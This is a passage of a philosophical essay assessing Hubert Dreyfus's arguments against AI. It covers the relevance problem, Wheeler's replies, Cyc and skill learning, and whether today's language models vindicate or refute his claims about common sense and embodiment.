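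This answers the example of the face, since a program can work out the eyes and the face together, but it does not answer the example of the bet. Someone solving the equations already has all the relevant ones, whereas a bettor has to work out which considerations are relevant. Papert acknowledged that resolving ambiguity was a serious problem in programming computers to understand speech, scenes and text. He also said that almost nothing was known about how quickly a computer could find the closest match to an item in a large list. A program has to find such a match when it looks for a stored situation resembling the present one.

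Built-in matching stops the regress more directly, because it lets a system respond to a feature without storing any statement that the feature is relevant. Wheeler describes a robot that Barbara Webb built to model how a female cricket finds a mate. The cricket's eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer a sound, and she moves towards that side. Two nerve cells, one for each ear, connect her hearing to her movements, and their activity dies away at a rate that fits the rhythm of the male's song. Sounds with a different rhythm do not produce the right movements, so she needs no rule for ignoring them or for deciding when to apply such a rule.

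So the regress depends on an empirical claim about human life as well as logic. Dreyfus claims that no fact keeps the same significance in every situation, so none can serve as a fixed signal of the context. He allowed that children may begin with fixed responses, but held that in adults the situation controls all of them. He also seems to require too much of the signals, because a program could guess from tables and menus that it is in a restaurant and, though it would sometimes be wrong, as people are, revise the guess if it led to trouble.

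It is also unclear whether such guesses would be good enough. John Holland and colleagues proposed in 1986 that a system could avoid considering everything it knows by applying its strongest and "most goal-appropriate rules". Wheeler asks how the system would determine which rules those are, and thinks this restarts the regress. Others appeal to Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, according to which people use shortcuts to find a satisfactory choice rather than the best one. Wheeler replies that if a person must judge when a shortcut is suitable, that judgement depends on relevance. If the shortcut applies everywhere, there is no reason to expect what it leaves out to be irrelevant.

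The second half of this dilemma doesn't account for the possibility that evolution or learning produces shortcuts that usually leave out the right things, as evolution evidently did for the cricket. But this reply is incomplete without an explanation of how shortcuts could work across the whole range of human activities, which the appeal to bounded rationality doesn't provide.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher and a leading defender of the idea that the mind is a kind of computer, admitted in a 1983 passage that Dreyfus quotes that there were no computational methods for bringing a whole system of beliefs to bear on a single question of what to believe. If "a Dreyfus" asked why anyone should think a digital computer could simulate this, he wrote, "the answering silence would be deafening". Fodor later called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem", the problem of when to stop thinking. His agreement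 is significant because he did not share Dreyfus's view of the mind, although it shows only that nobody had an answer in 1983.

### Skilled people and the classroom

Dreyfus believed that the relevance problem doesn't arise for skilled people with bodies and needs. In his example, people who are used to a classroom ignore the chalk dust in the corners and the marks on the desks but attend to the marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, they feel drawn to open the windows. They take for granted that writing on the board has no effect on the windows, even if they write "open windows". Experience has taught them which changes matter. When they notice such a change, they treat everything else as unchanged, except for things that their familiarity with the room suggests may have changed too.

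Dreyfus's account is surprisingly close to the logicians' default rule that facts persist unless something changes them. But the logicians write down what causes each change, whereas Dreyfus holds that people learn this as a skill, and that the skill alters how their surroundings look to them.

The relevance problem returns when something outside the current activity becomes important. Dreyfus answers with an idea from Merleau-Ponty. Someone who faces the front of a house already feels drawn to walk round and see the back. Dreyfus suggests that situations that have mattered in the past similarly remain at the edge of a person's experience and attract attention. Taylor had explained the bettor similarly. A person who wants to pick a winner already sees the race as an effort that could go wrong, so the death of the jockey's mother stands out. This describes experience convincingly, but it doesn't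 explain what makes the right things stand out. Dreyfus accepts that a causal explanation is necessary and looks for one in robotics and neuroscience.

### Brooks, Agre and Freeman

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots that had no internal model of their surroundings and instead kept consulting their sensors, on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself". Brooks said his simulated robot handled the frame problem this way, since it had no internal description that could go out of date. Dreyfus calls this an important advance, but he thinks Brooks avoided the frame problem rather than solved it. The robots responded only to a few fixed features of their environment and learned nothing, so they never had to cope with a change in what was relevant.

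Dreyfus makes the same criticism of Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a computer game in which penguins and the player kick blocks of ice at each other. Agre drew explicitly on Heidegger. Pengi represented things by their role in the action, so it treated different blocks alike when they filled the same role at different times. Dreyfus admits that Agre had understood one aspect of Heidegger better than he had himself, namely that people absorbed in a task respond to what a thing is for without first perceiving an object with a function. But when a block came close to the player, a rule determined the response, and the programmers had decided in advance everything that could be relevant, which made the game another micro-world in this respect.

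Dreyfus had more hope for the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who studied how rabbits perceive smells. When a hungry rabbit sniffs and finds food, this strengthens the connections between active cells in its olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives signals from the nose. The next time the rabbit is hungry and meets a similar smell, activity across the whole bulb settles into a characteristic pattern, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. Freeman called such a pattern an attractor. He found that the pattern depends on what the smell means to the animal, and that learning a new smell shifts the patterns for all the others.

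Dreyfus saw three advantages in this model. Past experience affects the rabbit's response without being stored as separate items, so the brain has no list of facts to search. Because the pattern prepares the animal to act, it can eat a carrot, for example, without first inferring what the carrot is for. And because the whole set of attractors collapses and forms again with each sniff, the animal can respond to something new and does not get stuck in its current activity. Freeman had programmed a computer model of the process, but Dreyfus said time would tell whether it was on the right track. He thought reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, was also needed to explain how the rabbit gets to the carrot and eats it.

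Dreyfus argued that even a correct model of the brain would not be enough. What is significant to people depends on their needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and culture, so a programmer would also have to model a body very like a human one. He thought that computers containing detailed models of human bodies and brains "haven't a chance of being realized". He gave no separate argument that a system must have such a body to learn what matters to people.

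### Where Wheeler disagrees

Dreyfus's *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* reviewed Wheeler's 2005 book, and Wheeler replied in 2008. He shares Dreyfus's diagnosis of the regress, but thinks it gives scientists no reason to abandon their usual approach until someone shows how a machine could work differently. In his view, one must explain what mechanism puts people in a meaningful situation, not just say that they are always already in one.

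Wheeler divides the problem into two parts: acting appropriately within a context, and moving between contexts when there is no fixed list of them. He thinks the cricket's mechanism solves the first part, because it responds only to the right kind of sound and so has its context built in. He also thinks such mechanisms can use representations. A robot that Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues described in 1992 steers towards a light while avoiding obstacles. As it moves, it makes a temporary map of directions to avoid, combines this with the direction of the light, and chooses its next heading. It does not record the shapes or absolute positions of objects. The map is a representation, but the robot never has to work out when the map is relevant, because it uses it for only one purpose.

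Dreyfus wrote that "all representational states are part of the problem". Franceschini's robot is a good counterexample if he meant every kind of representation. It does less damage to Dreyfus's main argument, because the robot has only one task and never needs to change context, which was also his complaint about Brooks's robots. Wheeler agrees that a collection of such special-purpose mechanisms does not obviously explain how people adapt to new contexts.

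To explain how people switch contexts, Wheeler turns to GasNets, small artificial neural networks in which a simulated gas spreads from some units and changes how others behave. What each part does depends on what many other parts are doing, and its role can change completely over time. Wheeler suggests that processes of this kind make context switching possible, and he finds the same kind of process in Freeman's account of the brain. He agrees with Dreyfus that such processes do not involve representations. Their remaining disagreement is about action within a context, where Wheeler allows that representations play a part and Dreyfus thinks they bring the frame problem back.

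Wheeler admits that the evidence for his suggestion is "far from decisive". Researchers had used GasNets to control robots in simple tasks, such as homing in on a target, and the findings Dreyfus took from Freeman concern animals learning to respond to particular smells. Neither tests the ability to see the relevance of a fact that nobody had connected with racing before, which the racing bet requires.

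## Common sense as skill: Cyc and systems that learn

Dreyfus thought that a bettor sees the relevance of an odd fact through long experience, not through stored statements about what is relevant. If so, everyday understanding is more like knowing how to ride a bicycle than like an encyclopedia, and a programmer who tries to write it down may find no body of facts to copy.

### Learning a skill

The argument relies on Stuart Dreyfus's account of how people learn, which Hubert Dreyfus illustrates with chess. A beginner follows rules about features anyone can identify on any board, such as how much material each side has. With experience, the player starts to notice features that depend on the position, such as a weakness on the king's side. A competent player sets a goal and looks at the board with that goal in mind. A proficient player sees where the game is heading. Shown a suitable position,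 almost all masters see within seconds that White must attack on the king's side to win. A grandmaster also sees the right move immediately, then checks its consequences before playing it.

Edward Feigenbaum, a leading developer of programs that apply specialists' rules, argued that people who learned to tie their shoelaces by a rule must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that this is like claiming that anyone who learned to cycle with training wheels now rides on invisible ones. The comparison shows that Feigenbaum's conclusion doesn't follow, but the brain might still have replaced the beginner's rule with better ones that nobody can report. Dreyfus saw no reason to believe in such rules, and thought one should trust the experience of skill until psychology or neuroscience gave a reason not to.

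Attempts to program expertise gave Dreyfus some support. Researchers at Rockefeller University and Cornell worked for years on a program to help diagnose blood diseases and then gave up. They reported that experienced physicians recognise patterns readily but "are unable to spell out in detail how they do it". The physicians might still have been using rules they were unaware of, but a programmer could not learn those rules by asking them.

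Dreyfus gave a similar account of how people deal with ordinary objects. Researchers had tried to state a commonsense physics, the principles by which everyday things stick, slide, fall and bounce. Even for the simplest objects, the principles became so complex and had so many exceptions that he found it hard to believe a child had them in mind. Douglas Lenat, who led the Cyc project, concluded that a program needed all the separate facts about water that newspaper writers assume their readers know, but no deep theory of water. Dreyfus suggested that there might be no adequate set of facts either. Perhaps people instead learn how to respond to thousands of typical cases, which would explain why children play with blocks and water day after day for years. The difficulties with commonsense physics fit both his suggestion and Lenat's, since one would also expect many exceptions if common sense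 consisted of a great many loosely related facts.

### "What else could it be?"

Critics insisted that hidden rules must exist, because nobody had another explanation of skilled behaviour. This argument is weak if few alternatives have been explored, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that AI researchers had abandoned the main one too early. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed perceptrons, networks of simple units that learned to classify patterns. He reasoned that it was easier to specify a device that learns than to specify intelligent behaviour. In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that single-layer perceptrons could not do certain tasks, such as telling whether the number of points is odd or even, without becoming impractically large. They also judged that adding layers would be "sterile", but called this an intuition and had no proof. By 1970 only a few poorly funded researchers still worked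 on networks. When Newell and Simon cited the lack of rival explanations in 1975, rivals were lacking partly because few people were looking for them.

Networks with several layers became popular in the 1980s. One of them, NETtalk, learned to read English aloud. Its designers gave it several pages of text, in strings of seven characters, with the correct pronunciation of the middle letter of each string. The network began with random connection strengths and produced noise. A procedure called backpropagation then adjusted the strengths repeatedly, each time bringing the output closer to the correct pronunciation. After many hours of training, the network could read aloud in a way native speakers easily understood, though nobody had given it any rules of pronunciation. It did noticeably worse on new text, and critics suggested that listeners were making sense of garbled sounds.

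A defender of hidden rules could argue that the network had learned the rules itself. One can always describe a unit inside a network as detecting some feature, however strange, by listing the inputs that activate it. The Dreyfus brothers replied that such features would amount to a theory of pronunciation only if networks with different starting connection strengths ended up with the same ones. Researchers looked for consistent features in NETtalk and found none. The test is reasonable, but a result from one small network is weak evidence about others. NETtalk did provide an alternative to rules, and so an answer to "what else could it be?", but it did not show that people lack unconscious rules.

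Dreyfus concluded that a computer simulating such a network is not a physical symbol system, because none of its symbols stands for a rule of pronunciation. By this standard, today's large language models are not symbolic AI either, even though their inputs and outputs are words.

### Cyc

Lenat thought earlier researchers had not tried hard enough to write common sense down. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter by hand what people know and assume everyone else knows. An encyclopedia leaves most of this out, because its readers need it before they can understand the articles. Examples in Lenat (1995) include that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. He avoided categories designed for one task, because he expected them to work well at first and then make the program impossible to extend. Once Cyc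 had enough knowledge, it was supposed to learn more by reading. In a television series that also featured an interview with Dreyfus, Lenat put Cyc's chance of success at 60 per cent.

Lenat knew how much knowledge simple sentences require. One of his examples was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Here "it" is the dog, but if the second sentence were "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it", "it" would be the window. Dreyfus thought that readers understand these sentences by imagining how they would feel in Mary's place, and by knowing how to get closer to something behind a barrier. Lenat proposed describing perception, emotion and movement in enough detail for Cyc to reason about people who have them. Dreyfus objected that Lenat had simply asserted that this could be done.

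Dreyfus's main counterexample was gift-giving. In a society described by the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu, someone who receives a gift must give something different in return, and only after a delay. Handing back an identical object at once amounts to refusing the gift. A programmer could enter that rule in Cyc, but the rule doesn't specify how long to wait or how different the return gift should be, which Bourdieu called a question of style. Dreyfus argued that people who grow up with the practice sense what is appropriate, and that only a stranger needs the rule.

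Dreyfus argued that a program without the skill of giving gifts could not understand some of the gifts in stories. People who have mastered the practice sometimes give a new kind of gift, or give one on a new occasion, and others recognise afterwards that it was exactly right. Lenat could reply that Cyc had only to understand gifts, not give them, but he wanted it to learn from reading, and stories include gifts like these. If Dreyfus was right, Cyc would fail by Lenat's own standard.

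Lenat hoped the program would handle new cases by analogy. If two things had some unexplained similarities, it would look for more. Dreyfus objected that any two things are alike in countless ways, and borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle. "Sally is a block of ice" means that Sally is unemotional, but being unemotional is not a property of ice. Ice could be called "unresponsive", but so could a bonfire, and "Sally is a bonfire" would not mean that she is unemotional.

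Dreyfus also argued that Cyc would get slower as it grew, because more facts would make the search for relevant ones longer. People who know more about a situation, by contrast, recall other relevant things more easily. Lenat admitted that search programs slow down as they grow, but proposed "judicious adding of meta-knowledge", meaning knowledge about which knowledge to use. He would wait until Cyc was finding distant analogies by slow searches, study what people know that lets them skip most of the search, and add that to the program. Dreyfus replied that such rules were "just more meaningless facts", which restarts the regress. This reply is inadequate, because a rule for searching can save more time than it takes to apply, as an index does. But Lenat assumed without evidence that people's shortcuts consist of further statements.

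In 1986 Lenat expected Cyc to need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), it eventually contained about 30 million assertions and had taken 2,000 person-years and $200 million, but the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting never came. Cyc did find commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it identified a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc contained the assertion that people who sit together know each other. For each such use, the company interviewed specialists and added what it learned to Cyc.

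In 1992 Dreyfus thought it "highly likely" that the hope behind Cyc would be over by the end of the century. Cyc's failure supports him more than the failure of scripts did, because Lenat's team tried to add the missing facts. But it doesn't prove that common sense is a skill. Common sense might consist of facts too numerous to enter by hand, and if so, a machine that could collect them itself might succeed.

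### Madeleine

Lenat's side cited the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, against Dreyfus's claim that intelligence needs a body. She was blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she had acquired common sense from books people read to her.

Dreyfus replied that Madeleine was nothing like a computer. She had physical and emotional feelings, a body that other people could move around in the world, and great skill in conversation. She could therefore imagine the situations in the books, and might have learned from many imagined cases without storing a model of the world as a set of facts.

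In *Embedded or embodied?*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1996) accuses Dreyfus of attributing the characteristics of a group to each of its members. On Collins's view, people have a concept of chairs because human bodies can sit, but an individual who cannot sit can learn the concept by talking with people who can. Collins spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists and learned to discuss their work like one of them without doing any of it. In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, Collins (2008) concludes that a machine would need to take part in social life to pass a demanding test of conversation, but would probably need only a minimal body.

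In Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins's *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (2007), the philosopher Evan Selinger objected that Collins understated how far experts depend on their bodies. Collins later qualified his support for Lenat. Madeleine was born with a human brain, which evolved along with human bodies and speech, and a computer doesn't have that advantage. Her case therefore shows that a person can acquire common sense with very limited use of the body, but not that a computer can.

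### Dreyfus's doubts about networks

Dreyfus welcomed neural networks as an alternative to symbols, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do. His example was an army project to train a network to recognise tanks among trees. The network did well, even on pictures it had not seen, but did badly on a new set of photographs. The researchers then realised that they had taken the original pictures with tanks on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus gives no source for this story, but the problem it illustrates is real. Many generalisations fit any set of examples, and a network may not learn the one a person would. Designers could rule out the unwanted ones in advance, but then the network would have only the common sense they had built in for that task.

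Dreyfus saw more promise in reinforcement learning, which does not need a teacher to supply the right answers. A program that played backgammon against itself hundreds of thousands of times had reached the level of a good human tournament player. But backgammon has a clear winner, whereas he thought no simple rule could score people's everyday behaviour. People's needs and emotions give them a direct sense of whether they are behaving appropriately.

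Learning what is relevant seemed equally hard. Dreyfus imagined a baseball manager who brings on a substitute batter and wins the game. The team's owner complains that, according to the computer, the substitute had the lower batting average. The manager answers that the substitute's average was higher in day games, and this was a day game. The owner replies that it was lower against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. A program could collect statistics on which features matter, but some matter only in combination or in certain situations, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Dreyfus still suspected that the brain does something vaguely like this, because its connections can store statistics "on a scale far beyond current or foreseeable computers".

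This left AI with a dilemma. Symbolic AI had to state everything that people understand by being human. A learning system avoided that task, but Dreyfus thought it would have to share enough of people's concerns and structure to generalise as they do. He considered an attempt to build such a system at least as unlikely to succeed as the symbolic approach, and wrote that the network approach was probably "getting its deserved chance to fail".

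### Language models

Language models are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text, largely by predicting what comes next. They have no human body or brain, so they are a better test than Madeleine of whether language can be enough. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, acknowledges "startling improvements in language handling". Current models can work out what "it" refers to in each of Lenat's sentences about Mary, and can explain why returning an identical gift at once would offend.

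These abilities support Dreyfus's claim that writing down facts and rules was the wrong way to give computers common sense. Lenat's team spent forty years doing this for Cyc, and systems that learned from examples surpassed it. The networks may well contain something that deserves to be called facts, but no programmer had to identify those facts or decide when they were relevant.

His other claim, that common sense requires a body and needs like ours, now looks much weaker, because language models have neither and still generalise well enough to discuss situations that nobody has described before. He didn't expect this partly because he underestimated computers. He thought it impractical to collect statistics on the scale that relevance requires, but language models learn from statistics on a very large scale.

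A defender of Dreyfus can point out that people with bodies wrote the text. Their needs and habits determine what they write about and which details they mention, so a model learns from human concerns without having them. People also correct the models during training, and Dreyfus said that whoever chooses a network's examples supplies its intelligence. But this defence gives up the claim that the learner itself needs a body, and comes close to Collins's view.

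Collins still thinks something is missing. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, discuss the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows has no prize behind it, and the contestant does better to switch. In 2023 ChatGPT failed on a "dumb" variant by Colin Fraser, but a year or so later models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to what people had written in the meantime or to corrections by hand, not to better reasoning. They then invented another variant, and a panel of models gave starkly different answers from a panel of people. They expected models to catch up on this one too. They also describe "overshadowing", in which an answer is so common in the training text that a model repeats it even when a small change to the question has made it nonsensical.

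This is a failure to notice what is relevant, much like the one in the tank story. But Collins and Thorne use it to explain too much. Models now solve problems whose solutions nobody has written down, which they could not do if they improved only by absorbing published answers. People, too, give habitual answers to trick questions.

Another of their examples is closer to the racing bet. Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper that challenged their method of detection, and they decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and they recognised a kind of attack on relativity that physicists had long ago stopped taking seriously. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to one another, and that models can't because they rely on written text. If so, the models lack access to the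 right conversations, which a body would not provide. Collins and Thorne can imagine a model joining a group of experts, though they think it would need a structured apprenticeship first.

Others have applied Dreyfus to current AI and reached opposite conclusions. Schuering and Schmid (2024), in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, conclude that systems combining networks with symbolic methods have only superficially overcome his objections, because the systems predict what to do without knowing what they are doing. But Dreyfus tested programs by what they could do, such as answering questions about a restaurant, so this conclusion needs examples of what the systems get wrong. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI*, an essay on how developers test language models, argues that the models' success has refuted the rationalist view of the mind that Dreyfus attacked. The essay omits his doubts about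 networks and attributes to him the hope that networks unlike the brain might "add to our intelligence", an idea he mentioned only to argue against it.

Dreyfus agreed that Lenat did not need to build a skilful robot, but suggested that even learning common sense from books might require bodily skills and imagination. Language models are strong evidence that such learning doesn't require a body. They do not test his claims about physical skill, since a model can explain how to tie a shoelace without being able to tie one.
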